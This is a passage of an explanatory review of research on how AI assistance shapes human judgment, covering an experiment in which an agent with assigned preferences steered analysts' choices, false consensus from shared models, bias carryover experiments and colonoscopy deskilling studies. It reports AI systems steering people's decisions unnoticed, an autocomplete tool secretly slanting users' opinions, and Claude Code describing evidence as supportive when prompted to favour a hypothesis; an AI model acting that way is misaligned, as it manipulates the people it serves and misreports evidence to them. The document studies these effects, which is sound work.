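The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. An analyst who accepts its choice of comparison method gets a different estimate, and may then apply the board's threshold to that estimate independently. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that they could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service from the agent's preferences on the analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

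This analysis was exploratory, and the strength of the 82% result depends on how the researchers made the predictions. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so each combination would cover only about three of the 50 analysts. If the researchers predicted the majority recommendation within each group of three, they would be right about 75% of the time even if every recommendation were random. The 82% is much stronger evidence if they instead worked out from the farm data which choices push the estimate past the threshold. Either way, a manager who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the estimate would miss this kind of influence.

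### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

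Only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments. The omission is less damning than it sounds, because someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason and may not think to say where she heard it. Repeating the agent's argument doesn't prove that it persuaded her, either. She may have accepted the agent's choice without much thought and later given the only reason she had heard.

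IT Home reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The study had only 50 analysts, and most of their choices matched the agent's, so it could have missed a moderate difference between groups. But it gives organisations no reason to assume that senior or sceptical analysts will resist an agent's preferences.

### Analysts who worked without AI

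The 11 analysts who worked without an agent took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who had one. Six of the 11 made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50.

These figures don't measure how much the agent helped, because the 11 analysts who worked without AI had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, so they would probably have been slower and made more errors anyway. The agent may well account for part of the difference, since Claude Code is good at writing statistical code. If so, an agent could reduce the mistakes that reviewers know how to catch while also influencing choices that no reviewer would count as mistakes.

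Because the study had no comparison group, nobody knows what these 50 analysts would have chosen alone. This doesn't weaken the main result, which compares analysts whose agents favoured opposite options.

### Whether a shared agent creates a false consensus

Anthropic's researchers warn that if many teams use one model with the same default preferences, their results may agree more than the evidence justifies, which they call a false consensus. If unaided analysts split evenly on each of the four decisions, two of them working separately would make the same four choices one time in 16. If both had agents with the same preferences and followed them as often as the analysts in the study did, they would match about one time in three. Someone who read both reports might treat the second as confirmation of the first, although much of the agreement came from the agent.

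The experiment shows that people follow an agent's preferences. It doesn't show that agents used by different teams have the same preferences, because the researchers assigned them at random. Other studies have tested how much agents vary when they work alone, and their results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that every copy of a model runs the same analysis.

*A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) gave both groups the same causal inference tasks. Their median estimates were generally similar. Separate runs of the same model produced substantially different estimates, but the human economists produced more extreme ones. The AI estimates could have had a narrower range because the AI runs made fewer bad mistakes or because they tried fewer unusual approaches.

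*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two agents with teams of human analysts. OpenAI's Codex used as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a much wider one. Both reached results and conclusions broadly in line with the human teams'. Claude Code also produced nearly three times as many versions of the statistical model as Codex or the human teams. Some variety may therefore be within its reports, and their users still have to choose which version to emphasise.

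The same study found that when Claude Code was prompted to select findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed essentially the same, but it almost always described the evidence as supportive. Teams that share an expectation could therefore get the same verdict from an agent even if its estimates vary.

Agents can also share expectations of their own. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same medical evidence under two descriptions. One named alcohol as the possible cause of disease, which fits what models already believe about health, and the other went against their prior beliefs. The agents concluded that the substance was harmful 100% of the time under the alcohol description and 12% of the time under the other. A hospital that ran the alcohol analysis ten times would have got the same answer every time, and much of that agreement would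 have come from the agents' prior beliefs.

The gap shrank to 72 points when the researchers told the agents to estimate the total effect of the substance on disease, and to 54 when they also explained that follow-up visits and medication came after exposure. The timing matters because an analyst who adjusts for something the substance caused can remove part of the effect she is trying to measure. Clearer instructions left the agents less room to choose a method that suited their expectations, but didn't eliminate the problem.

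Together, these studies suggest that a shared model is more likely to create a false consensus where its priors are strong and the instructions are loose. If its preferences vary from run to run, ten teams may get agents with ten different preferences. Their results could then vary as much as those of ten teams working without AI, even if each team mostly accepted its agent's choices, so varied results across a field don't show that its analysts are judging independently.

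None of this work measured how much results vary among people who use agents, which is what matters for a field of research. Anthropic has surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists as the first stage of a study that gives randomly selected researchers access to Claude Code. The study is mainly about productivity, but it could also show whether researchers with access choose more similar methods than those without it.

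Herdağdelen and colleagues also worry about AI safety research. Suppose several institutes study how often a model deceives its users, and all of them use that same model to plan the analysis. If the model tends to favour a narrow definition of deception, they could all report a reassuringly low rate even if none made a technical error. Outside funding and separate management wouldn't prevent this.

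### Possible remedies and the study's limits

The researchers suggest that agents present the strongest case for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first would probably not be enough, since analysts who had already stated a preference usually dropped it when the agent disagreed. But it would at least leave a record of the switch, which a reviewer could question. The researchers didn't test whether hearing both sides makes people less likely to follow the agent.

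Turner recommends telling the agent to point out each judgment call, explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and show how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. For the Greenfields task, an agent could calculate all 16 combinations of the four choices. If every estimate passed the board's threshold, the agent's preferences would hardly matter. If only half did, the board should know that before it decides. Some of these choices are the board's to make, and it could say in advance whether it cares more about yield per hectare or yield for the money spent.

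The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences so that they could measure the effect, and an ordinary agent may argue less persistently for one option. Obozrevatel adds that an agent's influence in everyday work may depend on the specialist's own views and how clearly the task is defined. The study covered one task for an invented client, so the analysts had less reason to challenge the agent than they would if real farms depended on the answer. A real deadline, however, could make analysts less likely to challenge it.

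The agent was also available throughout the single session, so the 86% measures deference. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test the analysts again without the agent, though giving an agent random preferences would suit a longer study of whether analysts keep those preferences.

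## Experiments that take the AI away and test what remains

Psychologists have run experiments that take the AI away and then test people again, mostly on tasks anyone can learn in a few minutes.

Suppose researchers want to know whether radiologists who work with a program that overlooks small tumours start to overlook them too. Everyone first reads films alone to provide a *baseline*, because some radiologists will already be missing small tumours. Half the group then reads films with the program and half without. Both halves get equally tired and practised, so fatigue and practice can't explain a difference between them. Finally, everyone reads new films without the program, so nobody can defer to its marks or recall its answers.

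If the assisted group goes from missing 10% of small tumours to missing 18%, and the other group goes from 10% to 12%, the carryover is

(18 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 6 percentage points

If researchers assign people at random to large groups, they can skip the baseline test and compare the groups at the end. They also need to check which mistakes increased, as in the proposed test with planted software flaws, because radiologists who have come to judge more like the program shouldn't miss more of the large tumours it finds. To show that the change lasts, researchers need to test people weeks or months later.

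### An error that outlasted the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and made the same mistake on the other ten. Under the first rule, those ten were 40% dark, and the AI called them positive.

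In the first experiment, 169 psychology students judged the samples. Those who saw the AI's labels deferred to them, getting 22% of the 40%-dark samples wrong, while those working alone got 7% wrong. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples after the AI was removed. The assisted group got 35% of the 40%-dark samples wrong with the AI and 18% wrong without it, while people who had never had the AI got 5% wrong. In a third experiment with 197 people, the assisted group's error rate barely fell, from 37% to 33%, even though the researchers had told them the AI was off.

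Some participants may have learned the AI's standard. The AI behaved as if 40% dark cells were enough for a positive diagnosis, and a person who adopted that lower cut-off would make exactly the same mistakes. This seems more likely than Vicente and Matute's suggestion that people were slow to start looking carefully again once they lost the AI. If they had been, they should also have struggled with samples that were 60% dark, where the majority is just as narrow, but the previously assisted groups got only 1–2% of those wrong.

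The lower cut-off would also explain how people judged samples that were half dark and half light, which the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, the group that had worked with the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 43% in the other group. This is good evidence that people kept judging more like the AI after it was gone, including on a new kind of case. But they were tested only minutes later, so the result doesn't show lasting convergence.

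Noticing that the AI made mistakes didn't reliably keep people from repeating them. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed some. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether warning people beforehand that AI systems can be biased and wrong would help. Among 198 people, those who were warned made the AI's mistake on about 14% of the relevant samples when they later worked without it, compared with about 28% for those who weren't.

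The researchers then repeated the experiment with 243 people, including a group that never had the AI. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 24% for people who had used it without a warning, 15% for those who had been warned, and 6% for those who had always worked alone. The researchers count this as a success for the warning, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the people who had worked alone. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the warning may have done very little. Participants who noticed mistakes estimated that the AI was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but a reviewer can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which cases to distrust.

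### AI advisers and human advisers

People also learn from other people, so these results don't show that AI has any special influence. Glickman and Sharot (2024) compared the influence of AI with that of other people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed people a set of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

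The network exaggerated the bias because that helped it predict people's answers. Suppose 53 of every 100 answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps predict which. A program that always guesses "sad" will be right 53% of the time, while one that guesses "sad" at random 53% of the time will be right in only about 50% of cases (0.53² + 0.47²). When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with this slight bias, it chose "sad" every time, but when they trained it on mostly correct answers with the same bias, it chose "sad" 53% of the time.

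Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. Their first answers became steadily more biased. The share that were "more sad" rose from 50% before working with the network to 61% in the last block. A comparison group saw answers from other people instead, and its bias did not clearly change.

The human advisers answered "more sad" 55% of the time, a weaker bias than the network's, so they had less bias to pass on. The researchers also swapped the labels to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of believing it came from an AI. People who thought the network's answers came from a human went from answering "more sad" 51% of the time to 55% over the session. People who thought the human answers came from an AI went from 49% to 55%. The bias therefore grew partly because the network's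 answers were more biased and partly because people believed they came from an AI. A human colleague with an equally strong bias would probably pass some of it on too.

Glickman and Sharot did not take the network away in this experiment. Participants gave their first answers unaided, but they knew that the network was about to answer too, and their judgments might have recovered quickly without it. An experiment with 100 people and the image generator Stable Diffusion included a test afterwards. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not. The comparison group saw no faces, so the experiment does not rule out that ordinary photographs with the same mix of people would have had the same effect.

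### Learning from an accurate AI

The same process can make people's own judgments more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, each time before seeing an algorithm's estimate. After 30 rounds with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, people's own estimates had risen by about two points. Thirty rounds with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were more than twice as large in follow-up studies where people worked with only one algorithm and did so for longer.

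Participants thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally large effects from both. If professionals judge AI's influence on them in the same way, they will remember the correct things they learned from it and overlook the mistakes they picked up.

The chess grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study also seemed to learn something useful from AlphaZero. But neither study tested people again after a delay, so we don't know how much of this learning lasts.

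### Opinions and ideas after the AI is gone

Opinions about social media have no correct answer, so researchers can test for influence by giving people AI assistants with opposite slants. Science and Technology Daily describes an experiment reported by Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, in which an autocomplete tool had secret instructions to favour or oppose social media. The tool changed what people wrote. Surveys weeks later found that the slant of such tools still affected people's opinions on social media and on harder questions such as the death penalty.

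If the effect is as described, it lasted far longer than anything Vicente and Matute tested. This may be because a person who accepts a suggested sentence ends up defending the view in what looks like her own words. But the newspaper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and the average opinion could shift slightly even if most people didn't change their minds. Participants may also have kept talking about the topic in the intervening weeks, and arguing for a new opinion may strengthen it without further help from the AI.

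The evidence on creative work is thinner. Dolan reports preliminary signs that people's ideas remain similar to one another after they stop using AI. If those signs are real, homogenization can persist without the AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people have come to think like it. For example, people who all learned to brainstorm in the same way might keep producing similar ideas that no chatbot had suggested.

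### Four weeks of discussing fake news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people recruited online judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or AI-generated. They judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

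Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by 21 percentage points on average, but it didn't make them better at judging new ones. Between the first session and week four, their accuracy before using the chatbot that day fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Over the same period, their accuracy on new items straight after using it fell by 15.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

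The researchers interpret the larger fall as growing dependence on the chatbot, perhaps combined with tiredness. But no group judged the same items for four weeks without the chatbot, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen anyway as people got bored. The scores at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, and they did not clearly rise or fall.

Even if the chatbot did cause the decline, people's unaided answers were moving away from the chatbot's. Rani and colleagues had removed every item it got wrong, so it always identified the fakes correctly. Nearly all of the decline came from participants failing to recognise fakes. That looks more like deskilling than convergence, or like people relaxing because they are used to the chatbot doing the checking.

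How the chatbot argued may also have mattered. People tended to do better afterwards on fakes they judged alone when it had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), and worse when it had asked how confident they were (−0.42). The researchers tested many strategies at once, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. Participants' impressions are a poor guide to what worked. About a quarter began as sceptics and came to believe that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole showed no improvement in unaided accuracy.

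### When people accept less advice over time

In several of these experiments, people followed the AI more over time. Vicente and Matute's participants repeated more of the AI's mistakes in the second half of the samples they judged with its help than in the first. In Rani and colleagues' study, the share of people's messages agreeing with the chatbot rose from 21% to 29% over four weeks.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found the opposite among people who considered themselves knowledgeable. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each person picked an option, read an AI's recommendation and could then switch. The AI advised some participants on every decision but gave others no advice on two of the eight. Nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right.

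The researchers defined "experts" as the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. When the AI advised them every time, experts whose first answer was wrong took its advice 56.7% of the time at first but only 41.4% later. When the AI advised them only some of the time, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The researchers think constantly weighing advice against their own opinion tired confident people out, and those who got occasional breaks did report less mental effort.

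The fall from 56.7% to 41.4% comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group, and it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.082). The evidence that silence affects confident and unconfident people differently is stronger, because the researchers planned that test in advance. On the last two decisions, the self-rated experts accepted 53% of the advice if the AI had sometimes been silent and 38% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, silence seemed to reduce acceptance slightly, from 73% to 68%.

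These results are evidence against the idea that people always defer more the longer they use an AI, but they don't show that confident people stay independent of it. The AI's advice was always good, so people who rejected it after a wrong first answer were keeping their mistakes. To measure independence, the researchers would have needed to include bad advice and see whether the self-rated experts rejected it more often than the good advice, since rejecting both equally would only mean that they listened to the AI less.

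The studies' results may differ because the AIs gave different kinds of advice. Vicente and Matute's AI gave a one-word label, which is easier to accept than to check. Wolczynski and colleagues' AI gave a written analysis each time, and people who trust their own knowledge of finance may find it easier to stop reading.

### From minutes to years

None of these experiments recruited professionals to do their own jobs. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and the "experts" in the finance study had only rated themselves highly. When the researchers used objective accuracy instead of self-rated skill, it did not predict how people responded to the AI's silences. Most experiments also lasted one short session. The exceptions were the misinformation study, which ran for four weeks, and the autocomplete experiment, which was followed by surveys some weeks later.

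A radiologist has read thousands of films and knows many signs of cancer, so sixty examples from a program would probably change her judgment less than they changed the judgment of people who had learned about an invented disease five minutes earlier. But she may work with the program for years. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the bias was still growing when the 300 trials ended, and by then people's answers were nearly as biased as the network's. We don't know whether an expert's judgment would slowly change as much or stop changing much sooner.

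How much of the AI's influence remains probably also depends on how quickly people find out they were wrong. A weather forecaster who picks up a bias from the AI's guidance can see the error in the next day's temperatures. A radiologist who has learned to ignore a certain kind of shadow may not hear about a missed cancer for years, if ever, and in the meantime the program keeps confirming her judgment.

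Researchers can't give doctors a deliberately biased AI to use on real patients. They could, however, have two groups of radiologists read old films with known outcomes, each group using a program that consistently makes a different mistake. If each group still tended to make its own program's mistake when reading new films alone a month later, the experts would have come to judge as their programs did. The researchers would then have to tell the radiologists which mistake they had learned.

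## Doctors and trainees who work without the AI they are used to

Some doctors already work with an AI on some days and without it on others, so researchers can test experienced professionals doing their own jobs. Most of this research concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the lining on a screen. She looks for small growths called polyps, especially *adenomas*, the type that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. The AI analyses the same video and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

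The usual measure of a doctor's performance is her *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. The rate doesn't show how many adenomas she missed, but patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. They wanted to know what happens when doctors who are used to AI work without it.

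### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Four Polish clinics introduced a detection program for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. The program then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors sometimes had its help and sometimes worked alone. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the program was introduced with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the program. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

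The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the study establishes the direction of the change much more clearly than its size. Most got worse, and only four improved.

After adjusting for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69. Before the program arrived, 226 examinations found an adenoma and 569 didn't, so the odds of finding one were 226/569, or 0.397. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.274, equivalent to a detection rate of about 21.5%, so the adjustment made the fall slightly larger.

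### Objections to the Polish study

The study compares two periods, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed between them. It had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment covers both differences, but over a third of the records lacked a reason for the examination, so the researchers couldn't fully adjust for why patients had come.

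Doctors may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas whatever program they used. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, which partly replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. However, patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier patients in ways missing from the records.

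The results with AI switched on make some general change more plausible. In the second period, doctors using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Detection would fall both with and without AI if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. But it would also fall in both cases if the doctors had become less careful and the program made up for only part of the loss.

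Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They add that randomised trials usually compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones by the same doctors, so if using AI makes those doctors worse when they work alone, the trials exaggerate its benefit.

The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck. But luck can't easily explain the overall result, because clinics with unusually low initial rates should then have improved, but detection fell at all four clinics.

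Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that doctors may have changed their habits instead. The researchers chose the short window to limit the effect of other changes over time. Their explanation is close to Osmani's. They think doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a program was also looking for polyps. If this happened in Poland, the doctors could still find the adenomas but weren't using their ability fully. That would be no better for patients, but a doctor could probably recover from inattention faster than from a loss of skill.

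Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that a doctor who trusts the program to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing every part of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

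### Two studies that found no decline

The closest thing to such a trial so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using a detection program, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

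| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

These results don't rule out a decline, though it would be somewhat smaller than the Polish study estimated. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop of roughly 5 points compared with 6 in Poland. The program didn't raise their detection rate in the second phase, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss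 of skill. Three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. On this view, the effect is real but wears off. The results may also differ because the studies counted different polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination (those that are larger or closer to becoming cancer) stayed the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed smaller growths. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, so it wouldn't have shown a decline limited to them.

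A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed colonoscopies at one hospital for three years after it installed a detection program in half of its examination rooms. The 53 doctors (the number given in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) continued to work both with and without the program, as the Polish doctors did, but their unaided detection rate did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the installation kept improving when they worked without the program, while the others showed no clear change.

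Doctors could have improved through ordinary learning over the three years, offsetting some harm from AI, and no group worked entirely without it for comparison. An otherwise enthusiastic editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), points out that the team included developers of the program. The researchers matched patients in the two kinds of room on their recorded characteristics, but doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers argue that these cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres across, were too large for the program to have made much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways they hadn't measured.

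Together, the three studies do not settle whether detection programs make doctors worse at working alone, and there is little evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Which polyps the doctors missed

Even if AI did make the Polish doctors miss more adenomas, their judgment would have moved closer to the program's only if the extra adenomas they missed were mainly ones the program also misses.

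Suppose 100 patients have one adenoma each, and the program would mark 90 of the adenomas. Working alone, a doctor used to miss 20 of the 100, including four of the ten that the program misses. After a year with the program, she misses 26 when she works alone. If the six extra misses are all among the 90, she has lost skill, but the program would catch those adenomas, and she still finds six of the ten it misses. If they are all among the other ten, she no longer finds any of the ten. Her detection rate would be the same in both cases, because she finds 74 adenomas in each.

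None of the three studies measured this, because they recorded what doctors found but did not report what the program would have marked in the unaided examinations. Researchers could find that out by saving the videos and running the program on them afterwards. They would also need a second doctor to examine the same patients immediately after the first, to find adenomas that both the first doctor and the program missed.

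Detection programs help most with small, subtle growths. If the Polish doctors' extra misses were mainly smaller adenomas, the program might have caught many of them. That would be closer to deskilling than to convergence. But the study found too few advanced adenomas to show whether the doctors had also started missing more of those.

Sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth that can become cancerous, would provide a better test. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that the benefit of AI for finding them is smaller or inconsistent. A doctor who had learned to look for what a program marks might therefore start to overlook them, much as people in laboratory experiments kept making an AI's mistakes after it was removed. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov similarly worry, in a letter published alongside van de Sande and colleagues', that doctors end up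 looking for the program's marks instead of for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues left these lesions out of their detection rate. They agreed that the decline might be larger with the lesions included, but had no data to test this.

Doctors and programs can also make the same errors because the program analyzes only what the camera shows. If a doctor becomes careless about looking behind folds in the bowel, both she and the program will miss the polyps hidden there, even if her judgment of what a polyp looks like hasn't changed. Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current programs don't warn doctors who have left part of the lining unexamined.

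### Learning with AI from the start

Unlike experienced doctors, trainees who learn with an AI program from their first day will have no record from before they used it. If a trainee overlooks the same lesions as her program, she may have learned to do so from the program, or she may just find them hard to see. The less experienced doctors in Norway had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so even their results don't show what happens to someone who has never worked without AI.

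Researchers can instead compare trainees taught with AI to trainees taught without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors once they were working independently, and found that those who had trained with AI did better. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. Such comparisons will also get harder as fewer hospitals train anyone without AI.

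Larger experiments outside medicine have randomly assigned learners to use AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their usual materials. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127% higher with the hint version. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower, and those who had received hints scored about the same.

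The hints prevented most of the harm, but students who got them still did no better on the exam, despite much higher grades in practice. A teacher who judged these students by their assisted work would have badly overestimated what they had learned. A hospital that assesses trainees only while they use the program could make the same mistake.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone took a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, and the assisted group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The assisted group had finished the programming tasks only slightly faster, and the difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a person most needs when reviewing an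 AI's code. The programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code or repeatedly fix their bugs averaged below 40%. Programmers averaged 65% or more, close to the group without AI, if they asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Only a few people used each approach, so these results are a reason to test such habits in a randomised trial, but don't yet show that adopting them would protect learning.

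Both experiments measured how much people had learned, but did not test whether learners who used AI made the same mistakes it does. Such mistakes could be harder to notice than gaps in knowledge, because a student who has learned a wrong method from a chatbot may think she understands the subject.

### Keeping an unaided baseline

In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy says that doctors need basic competence in standard procedures to use AI, and that clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce an AI program. More than 80% of the experts who voted supported each recommendation. But the recommendations rest on expert opinion, because there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. For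 the same reason, the society doesn't say whether trainees should start with AI or learn to work without it first.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, since a combined figure could rise while unaided detection got worse. Such audits would preserve the kind of record that made the Polish study possible. They work better for a whole clinic than for one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% by the usual statistical standard, a hospital would need about 800 of her unaided colonoscopies from before the change and another 800 from after it. Collecting the second set could take years, and she could be missing adenomas throughout that time.

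Several doctors also recommend regular practice without the program. Van de Sande and colleagues would schedule it in routine work or simulations, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want it for trainees, together with formal tests of competence and teaching on serrated lesions. This is sensible but may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 47% of their recorded colonoscopies without the program after it was introduced. If AI caused the decline, working without it almost half the time did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, and their detection did not decline. None of these studies compared doctors with different amounts of unaided practice, so nobody knows how much they need, or whether they also need feedback on what they missed.

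Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, would rather teach trainees to handle AI than keep it from them. They compare AI to a device that shows the position of the tube inside the body, which trainees learn to use and can adapt to not having. But that device doesn't tell the doctor whether she is looking at a polyp, so relying on it is less likely to change what she considers suspicious. Their more useful suggestion is to train doctors on simulated cases in which the AI and the doctor disagree. If some of these cases included mistakes the AI really makes, instructors could see whether trainees accept them.

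In *Reply to Lei et al* (2026), Mori and colleagues argue that some loss of skill may be worth accepting, as it was with calculators, provided doctors keep life-critical skills such as resuscitation. That is reasonable when the AI is reliable and someone else checks it. But a doctor who is expected to catch a detection program's mistakes needs to be able to find polyps without it, even if she rarely has to.

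A certificate could require doctors to show this ability before they start using AI and again every few years. None of the studies described here tested whether such a requirement preserves skill. For trainees, the first test would also provide a record of how they perform without AI, which they otherwise lack, but only if they took it before they had learned much from the program. They could judge a fixed set of recorded examinations, including some polyps that the program misses, and repeat the exercise with new recordings each year. Using recordings would spare patients the risk of having a beginner practice on them unaided, but it wouldn't test how well the beginner handles the camera.

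## How to measure whether unaided judgment drifts toward the AI

Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists every year on films they read without AI, and one of them agrees with the AI program she normally uses more often than she used to. She may have come to judge as the program does, or she may just have become a better radiologist, because agreement with an accurate AI rises in both cases.

Take a yes-or-no task on which the AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If she is right 80% of the time, the share of cases on which they agree is

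0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

If she improves until she is right 92% of the time, it is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878

Agreement has risen from 77% to 87.8%, though she is as independent as before.

### Correcting for expected agreement

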